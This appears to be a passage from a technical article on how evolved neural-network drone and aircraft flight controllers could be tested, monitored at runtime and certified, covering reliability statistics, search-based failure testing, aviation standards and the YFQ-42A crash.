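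Another approach is to let three separately written programs vote, so that the system fails only when at least two are wrong at once. If each program fails on one input in a million, independently of the others, two will fail together on about three inputs in a trillion. But John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested 27 versions of a program on a million inputs and found far more shared failures than independence would predict. Testing also cannot establish independence when shared failures are this rare. If two versions fail together once in ten million hours, a century of testing will probably not reveal it. Evolved controllers could easily share failures too, since they can all exploit the same errors in a simulator.

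Butler and Finelli also considered running the tests faster than real time, but saw little hope of this for flight control. Drone simulations can now run much faster than real time. The GPU simulator mentioned earlier ran 200 million quadrotor time steps in half an hour. If each step lasts a hundredth of a second, that is about 1,100 hours of flight per hour, and a thousand such GPUs could simulate three billion hours in under four months. If no failures occurred, that would be convincing evidence about the simulated drone but much weaker evidence about the real one, because simulators can be wrong even about failures that are far more common, as the Delft racing simulator was.

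The argument is about extreme reliability, but testing can support more modest claims. To support a rate of one failure in 10,000 hours, ten drones would have to fly continuously for about four months. Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, calls the levels that testers can justify scientifically "relatively modest". Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, shows that a useful reliability figure is possible in at least one meaningful case, and warns that developers who merely follow a standard may miss chances to reduce risk.

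### Tests that helped to choose the controller

The formula is valid only if the tests played no part in training or selection. The Delft team made every finalist fly 250 simulated landings and used the results to choose networks, so those landings can't also show that the chosen networks are safe.

Suppose there are 100 finalists and each crashes in 2% of its landings. Any given finalist has a 0.64% chance of completing 250 landings without a crash, but if their failures are independent, there is a 47% chance that at least one of the 100 will do so. The team would pick that one, and the formula would put its crash rate below 1.2% when it is actually 2%. With 1,000 finalists, the chance of this error is 99.8%.

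The simplest remedy is to fly the winner on 250 new landings. The team could also divide the 5% error among the 100 finalists, which replaces 0.05 in the formula with 0.0005 and raises the limit to 3.0%. That limit holds for all of them at once, including the winner. (Hagenaars and colleagues did not claim a crash rate. They compared medians and the spread of the middle half of the results, and a network could hit the ground hard in 60 of its 250 landings without changing either figure.)

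Testing on new landings in the same simulator corrects for luck but not for the simulator's errors. A better test is a second simulator that uses different equations and was kept out of the search, as it was for Ligot and Birattari's swarm controllers.

A held-out simulator stays useful only as long as nobody uses its results to change the training. If a team tests a controller there, changes the fitness function after a poor result, and tries again, the held-out simulator is helping to select controllers. If a test wrongly passes a bad controller 5% of the time, and the team submits 20 bad controllers in turn, there is a 64% chance that at least one will pass.

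Flights on the real aircraft include effects that both simulators leave out, but they are expensive. It takes about 300 flights without a failure to lower the upper limit on the failure rate to 1%.

### Repeated and unrepresentative tests

Independence is easy to lose on a real airfield. A team that makes 50 landings on each of five days has 250 landings but only five samples of the weather. Suppose the controller fails whenever the wind blows from a certain direction, and the wind keeps its direction all day. Five days without a failure show only that days with that wind make up less than 45% of the total, so the 1.2% limit is far too optimistic.

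The tests also have to resemble real use. Suppose 2% of real landings take place in rain, but the team tested only in dry weather. After 3,000 landings without a crash, the overall failure rate could still be as high as 2.1%, because the controller might crash every time it lands in rain. More dry landings can't bring that upper limit below 2%.

### Breeding dangerous flights

Most flights in random tests cover conditions that the controller handles easily. An evolutionary algorithm can search for harder conditions if each genome describes a test scenario and the fitness function gives more dangerous scenarios higher scores. For a drone crossing a yard, the genome might hold the positions of two obstacles and the speed and direction of the wind. The algorithm flies the same controller through every scenario and selects those in which the drone comes closest to an obstacle. Measuring this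 distance in metres helps because the algorithm can select near misses over wider ones before it has found any crash.

In *Test and evaluation by genetic algorithms*, Schultz, Grefenstette and De Jong (1993) of the US Naval Research Laboratory ran the controllers of autonomous vehicles in a simulator that could introduce faults. They used a genetic algorithm to search for combinations of faults that made a controller do something noteworthy, including minimal sets of faults that did so. Small sets are more informative than large ones. A drone that crashes after losing its position signal for two seconds gives an engineer something to fix, whereas a crash is unsurprising if a motor weakens, the wind rises and the signal disappears all at once. A fitness function can favour small sets by deducting points for each fault.

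Later work searched over starting conditions as well as faults. *Automated Search-Based Robustness Testing for Autonomous Vehicle Software* describes tests of a simulated drone that had to fly through an entryway. The search methods were a genetic algorithm and surrogate-based optimisation, in which a fast model predicts the result of a simulation so that the search can skip unpromising simulations.

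An automated search for failures can also score well without finding a fault in the controller. An unrestricted search may enclose the drone in walls, causing a crash that no controller could have avoided. Testers therefore have to limit the search to scenarios that a good controller would survive.

### The most likely failure

The most dangerous scenario may also be so unlikely that it hardly matters. Adaptive stress testing, the subject of Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2020), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, searches for the most likely failure instead, using reinforcement learning. The learner chooses the disturbances, such as gusts or sensor errors, and tries to make the controller fail without using improbable ones. Among all sequences of disturbances x₁ … x_T that end in failure, it looks for the one with the highest value of

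log p(x₁) + log p(x₂) + … + log p(x_T)

where p is the probability of each disturbance in real use, here assumed to be independent of the others.

Suppose a drone hovers 8 metres from a wall, and each gust pushes it towards or away from the wall by a normally distributed distance with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 2 metres. For simplicity, assume the controller does nothing. The drone hits the wall after one push of 8 metres followed by three of zero, or after four pushes of 2 metres. Compared with no push, a push of x metres lowers the logarithm of the sequence's probability density by x²/8. The single large push therefore lowers it by 8, and the four small ones lower it by 2 in total, which makes the second sequence e⁶, or about 400, times as likely. An engineer who tested the drone only against violent gusts would miss the more likely failure, in which a moderate wind keeps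 blowing it towards the wall.

The method needs a trustworthy model of the disturbances. *Efficient Autonomy Validation in Simulation with Adaptive Stress Testing* describes a version that also had to read the internal state of the system it was testing and could consider only a coarse set of starting conditions.

### Collecting different failures

Both kinds of search tend to return many variations of one scenario. Lehman suggests quality-diversity search as a natural way to produce varied tests that expose rare but important failures. With MAP-Elites, a tester could divide scenarios into a grid by wind speed and angle of approach, and keep the most dangerous flight found in each cell. The result might show, for example, that the controller flies dangerously only when it approaches with a strong tailwind.

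Variety may also speed up the search. In tests on a learned drone navigator, MAP-Elites and a Bayesian method discovered damaging disturbances earlier than NSGA-II did (*Cross-Layer Reliability Assessment of Learning-Enabled UAV Navigation through Adversarial Edge-Case Discovery*, 2026).

### Competitions in testing a drone autopilot

Researchers have compared such searches in annual competitions since 2024. ICST, a software-testing conference, now runs them jointly with a workshop on search-based testing. Entrants look for tests that make a drone crash or stray far from its path. The drone runs PX4-Avoidance, which uses camera images to steer around obstacles. This software plans the drone's path with a conventional algorithm, so the results are evidence about testing methods, not about the safety of evolved controllers.

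Each entry is a program that places box-shaped obstacles in an area of 70 by 40 metres. A test bench called Aerialist then flies the mission in a detailed simulator, which can take several minutes per flight. In 2025 and 2026 each program could simulate 100 flights per mission, half as many as in 2024. A test counts as dangerous if the drone comes within 1.5 metres of an obstacle. To confirm this, the evaluation repeats up to 20 tests per mission three times each and averages the results. The score of a test is

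10 × points / (number of obstacles² × flight time in minutes)

with 5 points for a gap under 25 centimetres, 2 for a gap of up to a metre, and 1 for up to 1.5 metres. Squaring the number of obstacles discourages programs from walling the drone in.

Shrinah, Bennett and Eder (2026), in *Symmetry-Aware Surrogate-Assisted Testing of UAVs*, recalculated the results on three missions that all the competitions shared. The table shows the totals of their figures for the entrants.

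| Year | Program | Tests submitted | Confirmed as dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | Pseudo-Random | 114 | 24 of 57 |
| 2025 | Evolv-1 | 116 | 20 of 60 |
| 2025 | TGen-UQ | 17 | 2 of 17 |
| 2025 | PALM | 216 | 40 of 60 |
| 2025 | Surrealist | 70 | 15 of 38 |
| 2025 | OptObstacles | 12 | 1 of 12 |
| 2026 | Intelligent-UAV-Gen | 159 | 43 of 56 |
| 2026 | TLQD | 300 | 21 of 60 |
| 2026 | Surrealist | 172 | 21 of 53 |

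Many of the submitted tests were not dangerous. Two flights through the same obstacles can differ, so a program that keeps a scenario because of one close pass will often keep one where the close pass happened by chance. The same bias inflates the scores of lucky controllers during evolution. TLQD also submitted as many tests as its budget allowed, so some programs may have submitted tests that were not expected to be dangerous.

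The overall winner of the 2025 drone-testing competition was a pseudo-random generator, which Shrinah and Eder (2025) describe in *Pseudo-Random UAV Test Generation Using Low-Fidelity Path Simulator*. Another entrant, Evolv-1, used evolutionary algorithms and is described by Lechthaler, Prandi and colleagues (2025) in *Evolv-1 at the ICST 2025 Tool Competition*. Shrinah and Eder knew that the autopilot's planner is biased towards headings close to the goal, which makes the drone fly along an obstacle instead of keeping well clear of it. Their program places one obstacle across the path and a second at right angles to it, so that the drone has to follow an S-shaped path between them. It uses a rough simulator, about ten times as fast as the full one, to discard layouts that look harmless. For this autopilot, knowing how the planner worked evidently helped more than using a more sophisticated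 search method.

All of that program's tests use the same trick, so its 24 confirmed failures may have a single cause. The competitions measure how varied the tests are but do not count distinct faults. The 2026 results show that a simple total can be misleading. On one mission, 17 of Surrealist's 20 repeated tests were dangerous, but the obstacles in all 20 together covered no more ground than about three average obstacles would, so the tests were nearly the same. TLQD produced the most varied flight paths on all three missions, but only about a third of its repeated tests were dangerous.

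### Why a count of failures is not a failure rate

Shrinah and colleagues also built a new program and scored it against the past entrants. They first simulated 2,716 random layouts of two obstacles, and the drone came too close in 265 of them (about 10%). They trained a small neural network on these results to predict the distance between the drone and the obstacles, then used its predictions to choose further tests. Of 900 simulated flights chosen this way, 375 (42%) were dangerous.

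The autopilot was the same in both cases. The missions differed, which may explain part of the rise, but most of it probably comes from choosing more difficult layouts. How often the autopilot would endanger a drone on a delivery round depends on how often real buildings and trees stand in such awkward places. The search did not measure this, so neither percentage gives that rate.

The improvement also looks smaller once the training data are included. The guided program found 375 dangerous flights in 900 simulations, but training its network took another 2,716, for a total of 3,616. At its observed rate, the random generator would need about 3,800 to find as many, so the guided program saved only about 200. The network can now be reused for other missions, but its predictions were less accurate on those, with a typical error of 0.7 to 1.5 metres compared with 0.5 metres on the mission it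 was trained for. Errors of that size are large relative to the 1.5-metre threshold for danger.

A search that finds no failures is even harder to interpret. Suppose a controller flies perfectly except in a narrow range of winds combined with one angle of approach, which together make up one in 10,000 scenarios. Results from other scenarios don't guide the search towards the fault, so 100 simulated flights have about a 1% chance of finding it. The formula for clean flights does not apply, because the search did not draw its scenarios from real use. The team could plant known faults in copies of the controller and count how many the search finds. That would expose a weak search, though real faults may be harder to find than planted ones.

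A team can add the failures it finds to the training scenarios to help repair the controller, but those scenarios are then no longer independent tests. Repeatedly alternating between searching for failures and retraining is a form of co-evolution, and an archive of old failures can help keep retraining from reintroducing them.

### Turning dangerous tests back into a rate

Rare-event methods also concentrate on dangerous conditions, but they correct for having done so. The best-known is importance sampling. Lipkis and Agogino (2023), in *Adversarial RL-Informed Sampling*, give the estimated failure rate as

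μ = (1/n) · Σ f(xᵢ) · p(xᵢ) / q(xᵢ)

where f is 1 if scenario xᵢ ends in failure and 0 otherwise, p is the probability of that scenario in real use, and q is its probability in the tests. Each failure therefore counts for less if the tests made it more likely.

Suppose a severe gust strikes during one landing in 10,000, and the drone crashes in 40% of those landings and in no others. The true crash rate is one in 25,000. A tester simulates 1,000 landings and adds a severe gust to half of them, which produces about 200 crashes. Each crash gets a weight of 0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002, so the estimated crash rate is 200 × 0.0002 / 1,000 = 0.00004, or one in 25,000. The random error is about 6% of that figure. Ordinary random testing would need more than six million landings to be as precise.

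The ideal q would sample only scenarios that end in failure, in proportion to how likely they are in real use. Every weight would then equal μ, so a single test would give μ exactly. Constructing this q requires already knowing μ, so Lipkis and Agogino approximate it by skewing the tests towards failures that adaptive stress testing has found.

The estimate can be far too low if the search misses a type of failure. Suppose the drone also crashes whenever low sun blinds its camera, which happens in one landing in 1,000. If the tests never include low sun, the estimate stays at one in 25,000 and its random error stays small, even though the true rate is 26 times higher.

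Including low sun very rarely is hardly better. If it appears in one test in 100,000, each low-sun crash has a weight of 100. A set of 1,000 tests will contain no such crash 99% of the time, which makes the estimate far too low. Otherwise, a single crash raises the estimate to about 10%, which is far too high. Drawing a tenth of the tests from real conditions limits every weight to 10, so one crash can't raise the estimate as far. But those 100 tests would still include no low sun nine times out of ten.

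Long flights also make the estimate less reliable, because a flight's weight is the product of the weights of all its steps. If a landing has 200 steps with an independent, normally distributed gust at each, and the tester makes every gust 20% stronger on average, the weights still average 1 but their squares average about 18,000. A few flights can then dominate the estimate. Changing a few important conditions, such as the wind for the whole landing, is safer than changing every step.

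The tester also has to know p, the share of landings with severe gusts, which comes from weather records and flight logs rather than the simulator. If severe gusts strike one landing in 1,000, the true crash rate in the first example is ten times the estimate, and simulating more landings won't correct the error.

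## Deployed aircraft and the rules for approving them

Flight logs from aircraft in service would supply some of those missing frequencies, but no manufacturer or operator has publicly reported using an evolved neural network to fly an aircraft in regular service. Military programmes publish little about their software, so the lack of reports is weaker evidence that military aircraft don't use such networks than that airliners don't.

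### What flies today

Most learned software on aircraft interprets camera images. The American drone maker Skydio, for example, uses neural networks to recognise people and obstacles. There are fewer examples of learned navigation. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* (Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer) describes a small network from Collins Aerospace that recommends cruising altitudes to the pilot, who decides whether to follow them.

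Learned flight control is rarer still. In the best-known test on a full-size aircraft, in 2023, machine-learning programs manoeuvred the X-62A, a modified F-16, in mock dogfights against a crewed F-16. Safety pilots were on board, and according to DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, they never had to switch the programs off during the dogfights. On small drones, PX4's two neural modes are still experimental.

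News about "autonomous" aircraft is limited evidence that neural controllers have been deployed, because "autonomous" means only that nobody is steering, and an autopilot made of hand-written equations can also fly without a pilot. The US Air Force is testing collaborative combat aircraft, uncrewed jets meant to fly alongside crewed fighters, and wants 500 autonomous aircraft in service by 2032. One of them, the YFQ-48A, made its first fully autonomous flight in October, according to Stassis (2026), in *Northrop Grumman’s YFQ-48A CCA completes first fully autonomous flight*. Another, the YFQ-42A, has fired a missile at a digital target over the Mojave Desert, according to Stassis (2026), in *YFQ-42A Vengeance becomes first CCA to fire air-to-air munition*.

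### The YFQ-42A crash

On 6 April 2026 a YFQ-42A crashed shortly after take-off in California. Nobody was hurt, but the aircraft was a total loss. General Atomics' *YFQ-42A Returns to Flight Testing* (2026) attributes the crash to the autopilot miscalculating the aircraft's weight and centre of gravity. General Atomics and the Air Force investigated together, the company changed the software, and flights resumed on 21 May.

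The company's president, David Alexander, gave Trimble (2026) more detail in *General Atomics President Explains Autopilot Fault In YFQ-42 Mishap*. General Atomics' standard autopilot has flown about 9.3 million hours on long-endurance drones that manoeuvre gently. The YFQ-42A has a new autopilot designed for hard turns, which had made only about 43 flights. Trimble calls it a "non-linear inversion" autopilot with protective limits that engineers have to program in, which describes a conventional design rather than a learned or evolved one.

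An inversion autopilot works backwards from the motion it wants. For pitch, it calculates

control moment = I · (wanted angular acceleration) − (moment from the air)

where a moment is a turning force and I is the aircraft's resistance to turning. The moment from the air depends on how far the lift acts from the centre of gravity. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a 3,000 kg aircraft is flying level, so its wings lift about 29,400 newtons. If the autopilot places the centre of gravity 10 centimetres from its true position, its estimate of the moment is wrong by 2,940 newton-metres, and it moves the control surfaces by the wrong amount.

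Alexander did not say how the error got past testing. He stressed that the autopilot was new and that the customer wanted to move quickly. If the 43 flights include the crash and were independent, they are compatible with a crash rate as high as 11% per flight. The 9.3 million hours are almost no evidence about the new autopilot, because they come from different software on aircraft that fly differently.

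An evolved controller has no line of code that calculates the centre of gravity. Varying the aircraft's weight and balance widely enough during the evolutionary search might make the controller less sensitive to a centre-of-gravity error. If it still failed, investigators would have no faulty calculation to find and would probably have to repeat the evolutionary search.

### From a requirement to a line of code

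The civil standard for flight software, DO-178C in the United States and ED-12C in Europe, assigns each program a level according to what its failure could cause. Level A is for software whose failure could be catastrophic, levels B, C and D are for progressively milder consequences, and level E is for software whose failure would not affect safety.

Take the requirement that a drone below 2 metres must not descend faster than 0.5 metres a second. The developer breaks it down into detailed requirements and writes code for them:

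if height < 2.0 and descent > 0.5, then descent = 0.5

A reviewer can trace the requirement to this line, and can trace the line back to the requirement to see why it exists. Testers use the requirement to write tests, such as a fast descent at 1.9 metres and another at 2.1. They then measure coverage, which is how much of the code the tests ran. If no test went below 2 metres, the last part of the line never ran, so either a test is missing or the code has no purpose. At level A, testers must also show that each condition can change the outcome by itself.

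The program that runs an evolved network passes much of this process because its code only does the network's arithmetic, and a reviewer can trace every line to a requirement to do so. The process fails one step earlier, when the developer has to turn "descend slowly near the ground" into detailed requirements for the code. In the 3,236-weight PX4 network described in the first section, the developer can only point to all the weights together as meeting that requirement, and the only reason for any one weight is that candidates carrying it scored well.

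Test coverage is also uninformative for neural networks. Bezzecchi and colleagues point out that a single test can exercise an entire network and give 100% coverage. Testers could require every hidden unit to be seen both on and off, but a few varied inputs would probably meet that requirement while covering very few of the possible combinations of on and off units.

All of this applies to other learned models too. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation of a draft standard for machine learning in aviation, describes the low-level design of any learned model as "not directly traceable to functional needs". The draft addresses this through learning assurance, which shifts much of the scrutiny from the code to the data and the training process. Developers have to show that their training data cover the intended conditions and that the model performs well on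 separate test data.

Evolved controllers are trained without labelled data, using only a simulator, a set of trial conditions and a fitness function. An assessor would have to examine those instead, including whether the search exploited any of them. A developer could formally make up for the missing data by recording the evolved controller's commands in millions of states and training a second network to copy them. The second network would have a proper data set, but nobody would have shown that the commands in it were safe.

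### Where the civil rules stand

In Europe, the AI Act is binding law, but it applies to aircraft mainly through aviation rules that the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is still writing. EASA (2026) published its first proposal in November 2025, and it is not binding until the rules are final. Ryan (2026), in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, reports that comments closed in March and that the agency had not published its responses by September. A second proposal will apply the general requirements to particular parts of aviation.

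EASA's concept papers aren't binding, but they show what it expects from applicants, including evidence that "errors in a data-driven learning process have been identified and corrected". Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA would at first accept only networks trained offline on labelled examples, and none at level A or B. A draft that EASA (2026) released in June adds reinforcement learning and "advanced automation", where a human may not be present during the operation. These additions bring the guidance much closer to covering evolved flight controllers, though much more would be needed before an aircraft using one could be approved.

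The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has started with individual projects. Its 2024 roadmap sets out principles rather than rules, including beginning with less critical uses and approving "learned" systems, whose weights are fixed, before "learning" ones that change in service. The second principle would rule out early approval of networks that adapt in flight, such as the height controllers of Qiu and colleagues, but not of most evolved networks. The existing airworthiness regulations still apply, and applicants negotiate with the FAA over how to show that a network meets them. The FAA acknowledges on its *Technical Discipline* page that assurance for such systems "cannot rely on traditional aviation design assurance".

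Collins Aerospace's altitude adviser went through this process. The company described the network, its training data and its test results, and the FAA agreed on a method for showing compliance. The precedent is narrow because the function is level D and the network replaces a conventional algorithm that needs more computation. That algorithm can presumably supply the right answer for any input, so testers can measure the network's error. An evolved flight controller usually has no such reference.

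The joint standard from SAE International and EUROCAE, two standards bodies, is meant to give both regulators a common method. It covers both uncrewed and crewed aircraft, but its first issue permits "only supervised offline learning" and covers nothing above level C. A controller whose failure would crash a passenger aircraft would be level A. The first SAE ballot drew about 1,800 comments, and publication has slipped from June 2026. EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still lists the standard as a draft, with a target date of 31 December 2026. EUROCAE also plans a separate report on reinforcement learning for June 2027. The standard will be voluntary unless a regulator adopts it as an accepted way to comply.

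Regulators may not adopt the draft unchanged. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the FAA objects that it concentrates on how developers work and gives too little attention to the finished model. The FAA wants measurements of the model itself, such as its expected error and how much its output changes when an input changes slightly. This approach suits evolved controllers somewhat better, because testers can measure sensitivity in any network, however it was trained. Expected error is harder to measure, since that again requires knowing the right command.

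Small drones mostly avoid certification. In the United States, a drone under 55 pounds that flies under the ordinary commercial rules needs no airworthiness certificate. In Europe, flights in the lowest-risk category need no individual authorisation if the drone weighs under 25 kilograms and stays below 120 metres and within the pilot's sight. An evolved controller could therefore probably fly legally on a small quadrotor today, with the pilot responsible for what it does. Certification doesn't fully explain the lack of evolved controllers in service.

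### Military policy

The US armed forces approve their own aircraft, so the civil standards don't bind them. They must follow the January 2023 version of Pentagon Directive 3000.09, but it concerns weapons. It requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", realistic testing, and new tests if machine learning changes how a system operates. Senior officials must review most new autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding, though the deputy secretary of defense can waive that review in urgent cases.

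The directive doesn't ban autonomous weapons or set a method for verifying a network. An evolved network would make a drone an autonomous weapon if it selected and attacked targets without further human action. A network that only kept the drone level would not, and the relevant check for it is the military's own airworthiness review.

### Runtime assurance, step by step

If nobody can show that the network is safe, a developer can try to make its mistakes harmless. Runtime assurance does this by putting a simple, trusted monitor between the network and the motors, together with a backup controller. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems*, a US report, assesses this approach, and the standards body ASTM has a voluntary standard for it.

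Suppose a drone must never come within half a metre of the ground. The backup can brake at a = 4.9 m/s², and it takes t = 0.1 seconds from a reading for the braking to start. If the drone is descending at speed v, the monitor has to act at or above the height

h = 0.5 + v · t + v² / 2a

At 3 metres a second the drone covers 0.3 metres during the delay and about 0.9 metres while braking, so the limit is 1.72 metres. At 6 metres a second it is 4.77 metres. In each cycle:

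1. The monitor reads the height and the speed of descent.
2. It calculates h for that speed.
3. If the drone is higher than h, the network's command goes to the motors.
4. If not, the backup brakes and climbs to a safe height, say 5 metres, before the network gets control back.

The gap between the two heights stops control from switching back and forth many times a second.

This rule wrongly assumes that the speed stays constant during the delay. The Delft landing network could command a downward acceleration of 0.8 g. If a faulty network did that for the full tenth of a second, the drone would be descending at 3.8 metres a second when braking began, and would need 1.8 metres to stop instead of 1.2. The limit has to allow for the worst command the network could give, which raises it to 2.3 metres. With a higher limit, the monitor also interrupts more flights that would have ended well.

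### Evidence from flight

The best service record for such a monitor comes from aircraft with human pilots. Since 2014, F-16s have carried the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, which predicts the aircraft's path over a terrain map. If a crash is imminent, it rolls the aircraft upright and pulls up at about 5 g. It has saved more than ten pilots, including a student who lost consciousness over Arizona in 2016. Its designers ranked doing no harm and not interfering with the pilot above preventing collisions, so it acts only at the last moment.

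This shows that a monitor with a conventional backup can work in service. It is weaker evidence that the arrangement would work with a neural network, because the backup seldom has to take over from a trained pilot but might have to take over from a bad network on every flight, and in attitudes that no pilot would choose.

Howard and Elfes's testbed also had a monitor, software that ended unsafe flights by evolved controllers. It could simply end a flight because the drones were tethered. In free flight, stopping the motors is rarely a safe backup.

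### How a monitor can fail

Sensor errors can make the monitor act too late. Suppose the drone in the example is descending at 3.5 metres a second but the sensors report 3, and it is 30 centimetres lower than they report. With the simple rule, the monitor acts at a true height of 1.42 metres. The drone needs 1.6 metres to stop, so it hits the ground at about 1.3 metres a second despite the half-metre margin. A network that uses the same sensors may be wrong at the same time because of the same errors.

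The backup can also brake less strongly than the monitor is designed for. To brake at 4.9 m/s² against gravity, the propellers have to produce thrust equal to one and a half times the drone's weight. If the drone is 20% heavier, the same thrust slows it at only 2.45 m/s². Stopping from 3 metres a second then takes 1.84 metres instead of 0.92, and again the drone hits the ground. A conventional monitor can therefore fail through the same kind of error that destroyed the YFQ-42A. Braking is also weaker when the drone is tilted. At 60 degrees only half the thrust points upwards, so the drone keeps accelerating downwards even at full power until the backup has levelled it.

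Some harms have no simple limit to monitor, such as a search drone ignoring a missing person or following the wrong vehicle. Others, such as overheating motors, can be monitored, but a height rule won't detect them, so they need their own limit. More limits catch more failures, but they can conflict. If one rule requires the drone to climb when it is near the ground and another requires it to descend when it is under a bridge, the backup may have no safe action.

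Evolving the network with the monitor switched on creates another risk. If the fitness function rewards a quick descent and does not penalise interventions, the highest-scoring network may descend at full speed and rely on the backup to brake every time, which would make an emergency system part of routine flight. The fitness function should penalise interventions, and some trials should run without the monitor.

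### Whether a monitor is enough for approval

Supporters of runtime assurance argue that it divides an untestable claim into testable parts. Suppose the network needs rescuing once in 100 flight hours and one rescue in 10,000 fails. If the two are independent, the drone crashes once in a million hours. Testers could support the second figure with about 30,000 successful rescues, many of them staged, instead of flying for millions of hours. The monitor and backup are also ordinary software, so reviewers can trace them to requirements and in simple cases prove that they work.

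Sceptics reply that the low crash rate depends mostly on the assumption that the network and the monitor fail independently. If just 1% of the network's failures come from a sensor fault that also blinds the monitor, the drone crashes about once in 10,000 hours, a hundred times as often as it would if the failures were independent. A rate of one crash in a billion hours would also require a rescue that fails only once in ten million attempts, which is again too rare to test.

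Regulators have so far been reluctant to relax their requirements for the network. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA does not automatically reduce its requirements for a learned component just because it is part of a larger system, and that the FAA gave Collins Aerospace's network no such reduction either. EASA is exploring runtime monitors as one accepted form of evidence. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* also considers them alongside other measures and calls for new standards and certification processes.

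For a small drone over empty ground, where the main danger is a crash and the backup is a well-tested autopilot, the supporters probably have the better case. For larger aircraft, a compromise may be possible under ARP4754, the standard for developing whole aircraft systems. It can allow a lower assurance level for one part of a critical function if an independent part meets the highest, level A. A level A monitor and backup might then lower the network's requirement to level C, the highest level the draft machine-learning standard covers. An evolved network would still fall outside the first version of that standard because it did not learn from labelled examples.
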